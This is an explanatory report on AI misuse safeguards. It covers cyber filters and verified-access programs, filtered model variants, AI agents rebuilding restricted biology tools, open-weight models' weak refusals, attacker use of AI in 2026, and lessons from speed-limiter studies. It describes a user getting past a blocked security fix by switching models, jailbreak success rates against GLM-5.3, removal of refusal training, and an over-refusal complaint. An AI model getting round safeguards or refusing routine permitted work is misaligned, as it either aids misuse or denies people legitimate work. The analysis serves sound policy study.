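./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post from November, describes the system from a user's side. The author, a senior product engineer, was building a product and asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in it. Claude Code found a simple oversight that would take one line to fix. The engineer told it to go ahead, but a safeguard stopped the work.

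The engineer knew about the Cyber Verification Program but objected to its terms. Applicants have to wait several business days, hand over an identity document and give up any exemption from data retention, and Anthropic may still turn them down. Criminals, meanwhile, can use open-weight models without approval. The engineer eventually switched to open-weight models hosted in the European Union, such as GLM 5.3, and used them to confirm that the flaw was real, help fix it and check the repair.

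Anthropic says its public models can patch known issues, so the engineer shouldn't have needed approval for the repair, and this block looks like an ordinary filter error. A more precise filter would solve this problem without requiring the engineer to apply for access. Anthropic says in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that it is still working to reduce false positives for secure coding.

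The engineer's other example is harder to solve. When someone publishes code that exploits a flaw, the engineer wants to know whether an attacker could adapt it to work against the product. Finding out means trying an attack, and Anthropic does expect people to apply for access to do that. The engineer can prove control of the product, but the model can't verify this during a conversation.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied to the post, but it has answered some of these objections elsewhere. Its *Identity verification* says that an outside company, Persona, holds the ID and selfie, and that contracts limit what its partners can do with the data. This keeps the documents off Anthropic's systems, though somebody could still steal them from Persona. Anthropic's answer to the objection about retention is storage that the customer controls, but *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* describes a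 gradual rollout to eligible businesses, so it may not help a small team soon. The wait has become shorter, with a two-day target for the tier this engineer would need.

Small firms and people who work alone have more reason to complain. A self-employed penetration tester can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team tier or OpenAI's Daybreak Red as an individual. Registering a business may not help, because Anthropic requires two certified testers from any firm without an accreditation or similar credential. Other people can't apply because of how they access the model. In *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, a user asked how to join and learned that Cursor offered this only to its enterprise customers.

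These rules serve a purpose because a large company with a public record is easier to check and has more to lose. Anthropic also considers whether a government could force an organization to hand over its access, and takes more care with organizations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. But small firms often have the fewest security staff and could benefit most from a model that does some of the security work.

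### One model for the public and another for scientists

Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, a good enough jailbreak of Fable could bring out abilities meant for Mythos users. Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, has suggested a version of verified access that avoids this. A developer would train a model on data with dangerous material removed, then make two copies. The public copy would get the usual final training and never learn the removed material. The developer would train the other copy on that material and other sensitive data before its final training, and only registered users, such as biologists, could use it.

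O'Brien thinks the public version could serve more than 99% of users, with enough biology for perhaps the first year of a PhD. The proposal assumes that advanced dual-use knowledge helps a fairly small group of scientists, while most of the risk comes from the general public. Further training can restore the knowledge that filtering removes, which is a weakness of filtering, but it also means the developer wouldn't have to train the scientists' version from scratch.

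Offering two versions could also make broader filtering more acceptable. Jerry Wei reported that, in Anthropic's experience, removing only very specific weapons material made little difference, and removing enough to matter would probably make models much less useful for science. Registered scientists would still have access to the removed knowledge. Students, doctors and unregistered researchers would lack it, so the developer would need an approval process that didn't exclude too many of them.

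Wei's concern about models that do their own research still applies to the public version. The scientists' version would need its own filters and monitoring, since anyone with a stolen login could draw on all of its knowledge. The method suits biology better than hacking, because a model learns hacking largely from ordinary code. Roland and colleagues' switchable modules would also provide both versions.

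### Restricted tools that others can rebuild

Verified access protects an ability only while people can't easily get it elsewhere. This is a particular problem for specialized biological tools, such as models that design proteins or other molecules. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes access tiers based on a tool's risk, with checks on who users are and whether their work is legitimate. A developer using this system might keep a tool's code and weights private but still publish a scientific paper about it.

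In *ReproBAIT*, a project of the AI Security Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild such tools from published descriptions. On each tool's main measure, agents matched two simpler tools, including a molecular design tool whose developers had never released its code. Attempts at these two cost less than $20 each on average. No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool.

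Keeping a simple tool's code private may therefore do little to control it. Publishing less about the tool might not help much either, since the agents matched the unreleased tool's score even with only the abstract of its paper. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) warns that such rebuilding could undermine safeguards against misuse.

However, the threat to restricted access is smaller than these scores suggest. A copy that matches a tool on one measure isn't necessarily as useful, and the agents may have remembered published code for the tools that were already open. The researchers also gave the agents the original training data. Copying a tool would be harder without that data, so a developer might protect a tool better by restricting the data than by hiding the code.

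Limits on the coding agents could help too, but only if most agents have them. Claude Fable 5 refused to take part in the test, but four other models, including the open-weight Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T, took part and matched the unreleased tool. Developers deciding which tools to restrict should probably consider how easily someone could rebuild each one, as well as how dangerous it is. If an agent can copy a tool in a day for $20, identity checks would mostly inconvenience honest scientists.

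## Open-weight models, where use cannot be monitored

Blocking filters, account bans and identity checks all depend on the developer running the model. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer can't notice suspicious patterns of use or close anyone's account, so the only limits left are the ones in the model's weights. If a safeguard turns out to be weak, the developer can fix it only in the next model.

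Users can change the limits built into open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that people with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. The effects of data filtering last longer, but fine-tuning can undo them too.

The developer can't recall the model either. Ordinary software presents a similar problem. In November 2026, the security company ThreatBook discontinued CyberStrikeAI, an open-source AI tool for testing computer defenses, because attackers were abusing it. Independent copies remained available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

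Some monitoring is still possible, because the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and many people pay a company to host them. The host can keep records and close accounts. In *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, the security engineer Vehent (2026) mentions malware from 2025 that sent requests to an open model through Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. Hugging Face could have cut the attackers off, but they could then have moved to another host or to their own machines. A license doesn't help much, since the developer has to learn of a violation before it can sue.

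Honest users often choose open models for the same reasons that make misuse hard to stop. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to an AI company, and no company can alter or withdraw the model once the hospital depends on it.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

On July 23, 2026, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights of Kimi K3, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a joint study of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. It describes two tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets toward a working attack when given 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. "The Last Ones" is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly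 20 hours.

The table compares K3 with the leading US models, which are closed, and with the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking until then. The exact ExploitBench scores come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| | Leading closed models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
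| Flaws turned into full control of the target | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the simulated network | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

K3 finished the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody gave it a way in and told it to. Real networks would be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a path open.

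K3's own safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network. Other open models have done little better, so attackers have had little need to train refusals away. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but complied after a few repeated attempts. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got around the safeguards of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, 64% to 100% of the time. None of those techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

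The institutes switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. This is the right way to compare abilities, but someone who wants to misuse a model is choosing between an open model with almost no limits and a closed one that blocks most requests for an exploit. K3 was probably more useful to anyone who couldn't get past the filters, even though it scored less than half as well.

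The scores also dated quickly, since Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, was far better than K3 at exploiting flaws.

### How far behind open models are

AISI estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that performs about as well as a given open one and counting the months between their releases. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025.

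The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a version of that index that covers only hacking. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open models took to match closed models' earlier scores for general ability.

| Estimate | Published | Subject | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
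| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Part of the difference is due to the subject, since open models seem to be further behind on hacking than on most other things. The Decoder suggests that filters on closed models may be one reason. The US government's science adviser has accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Claude Fable, and Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain very little hacking. If this is right, filters on closed models also hold back open models trained on their answers, though perhaps not for long, because developers can directly train their models to hack.

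The estimated lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make their models look better than they are. The estimates also cover different models. Raschka's figure for the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days, almost twice the figure for K3.1 Pro. The lag shrinks when a strong open model comes out and grows again as closed models improve, so careful estimates made a few months apart can easily disagree.

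All these estimates give the age of the closed models that open ones now match. Open models may not take the same time to match today's best closed models. AISI made this point about Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models whose hacking ability jumped in April 2026. It didn't know whether open models would repeat the jump. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano and colleagues judge that it can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview can. That would be a delay of about four months. However, Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has some interest in stressing the danger of GLM-5.3, and GLM-5.3 may not build exploits as well as Mythos Preview does.

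### What a limit or a ban still achieves

If a developer shuts a determined misuser out of its closed model completely, whether with a filter or a ban, the misuser can switch to the best open model and lose only the capabilities that model lacks. On the simulated network in July, this was roughly the difference between reaching step 17 and reaching step 28, so an attacker who needed only the first ten steps would have lost almost nothing.

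Open models will probably be able to do what today's closed models can do in a matter of months. A limit or ban on a closed model therefore delays a determined misuser by roughly that long. Closed models keep improving, so there is usually some dangerous ability that only they have, but that ability changes each year.

A developer also learns nothing from monitoring about misusers who leave for open-weight models. In its summary of Anthropic's data on misuse, the law firm Mishcon de Reya cautions that skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched, and that the data therefore probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing. If more misusers leave, a developer's ban figures could improve while misuse gets worse.

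### What attackers used in 2026

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers were using programs that direct an AI model through each stage of a break-in. Security testers had written most of these programs for their own work. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of these programs, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

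ARTEX, the program that drew the most attention, works with whatever model its user chooses. Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October. Vehent reports that the ARTEX operators mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash, a mid-tier open model, with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in supporting roles. The attackers exploited old weaknesses. For instance, a service for checking on loan applications gave customers' records to anyone who supplied a valid number, and the attackers tried numbers in bulk. Vehent describes account bans as a control that exists only "while the attacker chooses to be a customer".

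These attacks didn't require a leading model, so stricter limits on leading models would hardly have affected them. For routine crime, how far open models lag behind the leading ones matters less than whether any open model is good enough, and by the fall of 2026 several were.

Price could explain the attackers' choice of open models just as well as safeguards could. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. The trade in resold access also suggests that some attackers still want closed models they can't openly sign up for, and the developers of those models can at least look for resellers and fraudulent accounts.

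The NCSC added that the attacks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, and that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

### Whether restricting closed models is still worthwhile

Critics of strict safeguards can argue that criminals have open models, so the blocks on closed ones mostly affect honest people, who wait for approval or get a worse answer. Lawfare agrees that it is too late to contain these capabilities, because open models are now extremely useful for organizing attacks. Defenders need capable models too. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fight off an attempted break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026. According to The Next Web, SaferAI responds that attackers move faster than defenders, so a model available to both helps attackers more.

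The main counterargument is that defenders can use the delay. Participants in Project Glasswing could search for flaws with Mythos Preview for months before comparable open models became available. By early November, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel had fixed over a thousand in a month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The increase that the NCSC described three weeks later involved familiar weaknesses, not newly discovered ones. One would expect this if the head start had worked, though attackers may simply have been slow to change their methods.

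A head start is worth less if fixes are slow to reach users, because anyone can study a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave the model GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. A defender who finds a flaw with a restricted model and publishes the fix can thus reveal the flaw to someone with an open one. Defenders are also slower to use AI. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to favor attackers for now because organizations can't yet trust it to defend their systems unsupervised.

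Safeguards on closed models may also work better against unskilled misusers than against determined ones. Mishcon de Reya reads Anthropic's data as showing that AI has let people with little skill work at the level of much more capable attackers. Such people gain the most from a model and seem the least likely to set one up on rented hardware, so a refusal may be enough to stop them. But refusals are becoming less effective against them as others do the technical work. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes underground markets that sell jailbroken models and AI hacking services, and ARTEX is free.

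The displacement argument seems right about abilities that open models already have, because blocking those on a closed model hinders honest users considerably while doing little to stop attackers. The argument is much weaker for abilities that only the best closed models have, which in July 2026 included taking full control of a browser. A developer could therefore loosen each limit as open models catch up. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 already resemble this approach, since they depend partly on what other available models can do.

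Findings about hacking may not apply to biology, however. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its tests, and a delay of several months is long enough to patch a browser but not to develop and stockpile a vaccine. It therefore matters more for biological weapons than for hacking whether developers of open models remove dangerous knowledge before they publish the weights.

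## Speed limiters compared with cameras and fines

Speeding is unusually easy to study by experiment because most drivers do it at least occasionally, an instrument in the car can measure it, and researchers can compare driving with a limiter on and off. AI developers can't run the same kind of experiment on misuse, so vehicle trials can help with questions that the AI evidence leaves open, such as how often ordinary people override a limit when they can, and who does it most.

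### How much control the limiter takes

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) comes in three main forms. An advisory system only informs the driver, usually with a symbol on the dashboard and a warning when the car goes too fast. An overridable system holds the car to the limit until the driver presses a button or pushes the accelerator hard. A mandatory system holds the car to the limit on every trip, with at most an override button for emergencies.

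Trucks have for decades used a simpler device that caps their top speed without detecting the local limit. A truck capped at 65 mph can therefore drive at 65 on a 25 mph street, as Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2024) point out in *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation Analysis and Findings*.

When drivers can choose whether to use a speed limiter, its effect depends heavily on how often they have to choose. In *Would those who need ISA, use it?*, Jamson (2006) tested a limiter that drivers had to accept or reject each time the speed limit changed. Ten people used it in a driving simulator and eight on real roads, and they kept it on for about half of their driving time. In the simulator, it cut the time spent well over the limit by about 30% in urban areas and made no difference on faster roads. On real roads, drivers often left it off to keep up with traffic, and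 those who said they enjoyed speeding used it less. Eighteen people are too few for precise figures, but larger trials found a similar pattern.

### The UK trials

*Overall Field Trial Results* (Lai, Chorlton and Carsten, 2007) describes four trials funded by the UK's Department for Transport. The researchers fitted speed limiters to 20 cars and lent them to private motorists and to people who drove for work, in and around the city of Leeds and in mostly rural Leicestershire. Each of the 79 drivers had a car for six months. The limiter was off for the first month, on for the next four and off again for the last. The cars covered 570,660 km, including 352,109 km during the months with the limiter on.

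When a driver tried to exceed the limit, the limiter reduced engine power, and it braked gently if the car was more than 2% over. The driver could override it by pressing a red button on the steering wheel or pushing the accelerator to the floor. The limiter came back on when the car's speed fell below the limit, so drivers had to override it again the next time they wanted to speed.

The table shows how much of the distance drivers covered above the speed limit, and how much they covered after overriding the limiter.

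| Speed limit | Speeding, month before | Speeding, limiter on | Speeding, month after | Distance on override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 43.2% | 42.4% | 46.8% | 13.3% |
| 30 mph | 39.5% | 35.0% | 39.0% | 8.1% |
| 40 mph | 28.4% | 23.9% | 28.5% | 7.7% |
| 50 mph | 27.8% | 24.1% | 28.7% | 7.0% |
| 60 mph | 6.8% | 5.7% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| 70 mph | 31.3% | 24.5% | 33.0% | 16.3% |

Speeding fell by roughly a tenth to a fifth on roads with limits other than 20 or 60 mph. The 20 mph figures are based on little driving, and few people could speed on the 60 mph roads anyway because these are mostly winding country roads.

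These percentages understate the limiter's effect. On 30 mph roads, drivers were still over the limit for 35% of the distance, although they overrode the system for only 8%. The designers had allowed some extra power so that cars could reach the limit uphill, which let the cars drift slightly over it on flat roads. Many drivers also stopped watching the speedometer and drove as fast as the limiter allowed, so their speeds clustered just below and just above the limit.

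High speeds are a better guide to the effect. On 70 mph roads, the speed that drivers exceeded for only 15% of the distance fell from 78.0 to 73.7 mph on average, and on 30 mph roads it fell from 34.7 to 32.2 mph. When the researchers switched the limiter off after four months, these figures rose to 76.9 and 34.8 mph, so slower driving had apparently not become a habit. In questionnaires at the end of the trial, drivers reported a weaker intention to speed than before it, but they were also more likely to say that speeding would make them feel good.

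Across all roads, drivers overrode the limiter for about 9% of the distance, far less than Jamson's volunteers, who drove without it half the time. Some groups used the override much more than others. The researchers had asked the drivers before the trial how strongly they intended to speed in several situations, and they split them into two groups at the median answer.

| Drivers | On override, 30 mph roads | On override, 70 mph roads |
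|---|---|---|
| Men | 9.3% | 18.3% |
| Women | 6.6% | 12.9% |
| Stronger intention to speed | 7.8% | 20.1% |
| Weaker intention to speed | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| Private motorists | 10.6% | 13.8% |
| People driving for work | 5.5% | 19.6% |

Drivers under 40 also overrode the limiter more than older ones. Lai and colleagues describe a "general tendency for those who need it most to use it least". This was true on 70 mph roads, where would-be speeders used the override almost twice as much as other drivers, but not on 30 mph roads, where a speeding car is most likely to meet a pedestrian and would-be speeders used the override slightly less. The limiter still seems to have reduced speeding about equally among would-be speeders and other drivers.

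Still, a 9% override rate could eliminate more than 9% of the safety benefit if the most dangerous drivers do most of the overriding. This weakness is more severe in the refusals built into open-weight AI models, because people who want to misuse a model have a reason to remove its refusals, while most other users have little reason to.

Drivers also overrode the limiter more often as they gained experience, and the researchers couldn't find a point at which this leveled off, so four months may be too short to predict how people would use a limiter over several years. The drivers were volunteers, and the researchers turned away anyone with a conviction for an offense such as drunk driving or with more than two accidents in the past three years. The most reckless drivers might have overridden the limiter much more often.

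The trials were too small to measure crashes, so the researchers counted sudden hard braking, which often means a near miss. They found 19 cases in 308,320 km with the limiter working (about 6 per 100,000 km) and 24 in 242,860 km with it off or overridden (about 10 per 100,000 km). The difference is encouraging, but it is based on only 43 cases.

At the end, 54% of the drivers were willing to have a limiter in their own car if using it was voluntary, and they would have paid £111 for it on average. 56% approved of making every driver use one, and 62% approved of requiring it in all new cars. One reason compulsion was at least as popular as choice could be that drivers felt less safe with the limiter when overtaking or in fast traffic, which would be less of a problem if the cars around them had limiters too.

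### New York City's fleet

New York City gave its employees much less choice. It has fitted 500 of its vehicles, from sedans to school buses and dump trucks, with a limiter. Drivers can't switch it off, but a dashboard button suspends it for 15 seconds, long enough to merge onto a highway or get out of danger. During the study, the limiter activated only when a vehicle was 11 mph over the speed limit, a margin the city chose to help drivers get used to the limiter.

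Yahoodik and colleagues, most of whom work at a US Department of Transportation research center, compared 270 vehicles that had limiters with 270 that didn't. They matched the groups as closely as they could by model, year and city agency, and examined the 60 days before and after the city activated each limiter. Since a driver stuck in traffic can't speed, they counted only the time a vehicle spent above the speed limit or no more than 5 mph below it.

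Before activation, the vehicles spent 3.17% of this time more than 11 mph over the limit. Afterward they spent 1.14%, a drop of 64%. In the vehicles without limiters, the share rose slightly, from 3.13% to 3.43%, so the weather or a change in traffic can't easily explain the improvement. Speeding by less than 11 mph didn't change, as expected, since the limiters don't act on it.

Some serious speeding remained because the limiter can stop a vehicle from accelerating but doesn't brake. A vehicle can still go too fast downhill or when it enters a zone with a lower limit. Drivers could also use the 15-second button.

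With the limiters, serious speeding fell by 82% on roads with a 50 mph limit but by only half on 25 mph streets, where vehicles are most likely to hit someone on foot. The fixed margin may be part of the reason, because it lets a driver exceed a 50 mph limit by 22% and a 25 mph limit by 44%. Yahoodik and colleagues suggest trying a 20% margin everywhere, which would hold vehicles to 30 mph on a 25 mph street.

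The city also fitted limiters to vehicles with a history of speeding, and the researchers studied 130 of them. The time these vehicles spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell by 49%. This suggests that a limiter works on habitual speeders if they can't turn it off, but the evidence is weaker than for the main group because it covers only 30 days before and after installation and has no comparison vehicles. If the city picked some vehicles after an unusually bad period, their speeding would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. The vehicles also spent slightly more time speeding by up to 11 mph, so some drivers may have gone as fast as the limiter allowed.

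London has had similar results with its buses, about half of which had limiters by August 2024. Transport for London studied two routes and found that the share of time buses spent speeding in 20 mph zones fell from 14.9% to 1.0% on one and from 17.8% to 3.3% on the other.

New York's percentages aren't directly comparable with those from the UK trials. New York's main figure covers only speeding by more than 11 mph, while the UK figures count driving even slightly over the limit. The drivers' situations also differed, because New York's were at work in vehicles owned by their employer, which tracks the whole fleet in real time. A manager who sees someone misusing the override can change that vehicle's settings remotely. The city thus combines a built-in limit with monitoring, which it uses partly to protect the limit.

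### Whether private drivers accept a mandatory limiter

An employer can impose a limiter on its own vehicles, but a government that wants one in every private car needs public support. *Driver acceptance of mandatory intelligent speed adaptation* (Katteler, 2005) describes how the Dutch transport ministry tested drivers' acceptance of limiters in the city of Tilburg. Over a year, 120 residents of one district each drove one of 20 cars for six weeks. The cars cut the fuel supply when the driver tried to exceed the limit, and had a button for emergencies.

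During the test, 65% of drivers favored a mandatory limiter, and 68% did two months after it. The study team had asked 17 people involved in the project beforehand, and nine of them thought that at most 35% of drivers would accept one.

It's harder to say whether driving with the limiter made people like it more, because the answer depends on the baseline. Support among the test drivers appeared to fall from 84% at the first survey, but the district had already received a lot of information about the project, and Katteler thinks the attention had temporarily raised support. Support was initially about 54% among people outside the district, who had heard little or nothing about the trial. Katteler treats that as a fairer baseline, and from there the test drivers' support rose by more than ten points.

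Neighbors who never drove the cars ended up about as favorable toward the limiter as the test drivers, so information and sharing the road with limited cars may have been enough to persuade people. When Katteler asked test drivers, 58% said the experience had improved their opinion of the limiter and 15% said it had worsened it. The main complaint was that other drivers followed the limited cars closely and made the people in them feel rushed.

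Drivers who have not used limiters are more divided. Yahoodik and colleagues cite a US survey of 1,802 people in which 64% found an advisory system acceptable and 52% accepted one that prevents the car from accelerating beyond the speed limit. Frequent speeders were less likely to accept either.

### When switching off is easy

The European Union chose a mild version of intelligent speed assistance (ISA). Since July 2024, every new car sold there has had to include it, but manufacturers can choose whether it sounds a warning, vibrates, pushes back on the accelerator or controls the car's speed. The system comes on each time the car starts, and the driver can switch it off only for that trip.

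The UK consumer organization Which? surveyed 1,561 car owners in January 2025, and 46% of those with speed assistance said they turned it off at least some of the time. Speed assistance was the least popular of the five safety features in the survey, and 34% of users sometimes switched off automatic emergency braking. The UK hasn't adopted the EU rules, but most cars sold there use software designed for both markets.

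Truck drivers seem more tolerant of speed assistance. In a German Road Safety Council survey of more than 500 of them, 16% said they turned it off, while 56% turned off the system that keeps a truck in its lane. The European Transport Safety Council, which describes the results in *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026), blames poor training more than disregard for safety for drivers turning the systems off. About a third of the drivers had received no instruction in how the systems worked, and 53% found the frequent warnings, errors and interventions distracting or annoying.

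Neither survey measured how much driving people did with the system off. Someone who switched it off once would count the same as someone who does so every morning, so the figures can't be compared with the 9% of distance driven on override in the UK trials.

Drivers get annoyed partly because the car gets the speed limit wrong. Its camera may read an unofficial sign or one meant for a parallel road. One driver told Which? that a Hyundai had reported a limit of 80 mph in a 30 mph zone. New York had similar trouble with its GPS maps. Some of the city's roads run side by side or on top of each other, and the limiter sometimes applied too low a limit. Staff had to draw boundaries around the problem areas by hand. A mistake like this resembles a false refusal by an AI model, and it gives the driver a reason to get rid of the safeguard.

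Better maps and cameras would solve only part of the problem. Most of the people who had switched off speed assistance told Which? they felt they didn't need it. Even a system that never misread a sign would annoy drivers who want to speed or who are confident they can drive safely without help.

The designs also differ in how long an override lasts. In New York, pressing the button overrides the limiter for 15 seconds. In the UK trials, an override lasted until the car slowed below the limit. In a new European car, switching the system off disables it for the rest of the trip. Passing a truck takes only a few seconds, so a short override can meet most legitimate needs while making sustained speeding tedious. Verified access to AI models is closer to the European design, since an approval normally stays in force until the developer withdraws it.

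### What cameras and fines achieve

A government can get results from speed cameras within months because a camera affects every car that passes. A limiter affects only the car that has one, so the government would wait many years for new cars with limiters to replace the cars already on the road.

Research on cameras has the advantage of measuring crashes directly. Wilson, Willis and colleagues (2010) reviewed 35 studies in *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths*, for the health research organization Cochrane. Compared with sites without cameras, average speeds fell by 1% to 15% and the share of vehicles speeding fell by 14% to 65%. Crashes near the cameras fell by 8% to 49%. The direction of the effect was consistent, but the reviewers rated the studies as moderate quality at best. Authorities often put cameras where many crashes have recently happened, and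 crashes at such places tend to fall even without a camera.

The equivalent figures for limiters are mostly forecasts. PROSPER, an EU-funded project covering six countries and summarized by Yahoodik and colleagues, predicted that deaths would fall by 19% to 28% if people bought ISA by choice and by 26% to 50% if governments required it. These predictions depend on how much people use the system, so the surveys of drivers who switch it off are a reason for some caution.

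A camera's main weakness is that it works in only one place. Jamson, citing earlier research, compares cameras with speed humps because drivers slow down for both and can then speed up again. In the UK trials, the limiter worked on every road on its map. Its effect ended when the researchers switched it off, much as a camera's effect ends once the driver has passed it, so neither seems to change what drivers want to do.

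New York uses both measures, which gives a rough indication of their combined effect. Its cameras are only on local streets and, during the study, issued tickets at about the speed at which the city's limiters activated. Before the limiters were installed, the city's vehicles spent 0.7% of their time on 25 mph streets driving more than 11 mph over the limit, compared with 13.6% on 35 mph roads. Cameras probably explain some of this difference, although traffic lights, stop signs and double-parked vehicles also make it hard to drive fast on local streets. The limiters then halved the remaining speeding on these streets, so they seem to reduce speeding further even where cameras already operate.

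Cameras may also have helped the limiters spread. The city later reduced the margin on its limiters from 11 to 10 mph to avoid camera tickets. An employer that gets tickets when its drivers speed has a financial reason to stop them, and a limiter is a simple way to do it.

Tickets don't stop everyone. When New York looked for vehicles with a history of speeding, it found 27 that qualified mainly because they had at least three camera tickets in the past 18 months. Another 14 had at least ten tickets since 2021 but none in the past 18 months. Their drivers may have learned from the penalties, or the vehicles may have gone to different employees. Cameras identify vehicles, so when several people share one, the person who was speeding may not be penalized.

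Most speeding goes unpunished. In the first month of the UK trials, with the limiter off, drivers exceeded the limit for about a third of the distance they covered on 30, 40 and 70 mph roads. No police force could penalize more than a tiny fraction of that. The drivers sped even though they had signed an agreement that covered data collection and the cars were recording their speed ten times a second, presumably because they didn't expect the researchers to punish them. Recording what people do may have little effect unless they think they could be penalized. This is a reason to doubt that an AI company's monitoring deters much misuse if users rarely hear of anyone losing an account.

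None of these studies compared cameras with limiters on similar roads and drivers, so they don't show which a government should spend more on. They do suggest that each covers a gap in the other, since cameras reach drivers who would never accept a limiter, and limiters keep working between cameras. Neither stops drivers who speed constantly despite tickets and would switch off a limiter if they could.

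### Limiters as a sentence

Some US jurisdictions now order this last group to install a limiter. The issue drew particular attention after a driver with a history of speeding ran a red light at 103 mph and killed nine people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major crashes, concluded that ISA could prevent such repeat speeding, and in January 2024 it recommended some form of ISA for all new cars. The District of Columbia passed the first US law on court-ordered limiters the next month.

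On July 1, 2026, Virginia became the first state with a statewide speed limiter program, according to *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers* (Boleman, 2026). A judge may order a limiter for someone convicted of driving at least 20 mph over the limit or faster than 85 mph. If the driver was convicted of going faster than 100 mph, the judge must order one for 60 days to six months. Street racers can be required to use a limiter for six months to two years.

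Drivers can also enter the program without a judge's order. The Virginia DMV normally suspends a driver's license for 90 days when the driver collects too many penalty points. The driver now has 30 days to choose between that suspension and nine months with a limiter. The limiter restriction lasts three times as long and the driver must pay any program fees, but can keep driving. If the state publishes how many drivers choose each option, researchers could learn something about how people value the two penalties.

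Supporters of the law prefer limiters to suspension mainly because people can lose their jobs when their licenses are suspended. Scott Surovell, the state senate majority leader, told Boleman that speeding cases are a "real conundrum" for prosecutors and judges who are trying not to disrupt someone's whole life. If the only effective penalty seems too harsh, a court may reduce the charge and leave the driver free to speed again. A limiter gives the court an option between a fine and a suspension. It also directly restricts the car's speed, while a suspension depends on the driver to obey it, and many suspended drivers keep driving.

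However, the device restricts only the car it's installed in, and the driver could borrow another one. Virginia requires a limiter in every vehicle the driver owns or co-owns. It also issues a restricted license showing that the driver is in the program, which a police officer can see when stopping the driver in a friend's car. LifeSafer, which makes the devices, says they send a notification if someone removes or alters them. This monitoring matters more here than in the UK trials or New York's fleet, because the program selects people who have already shown that they like to drive fast.

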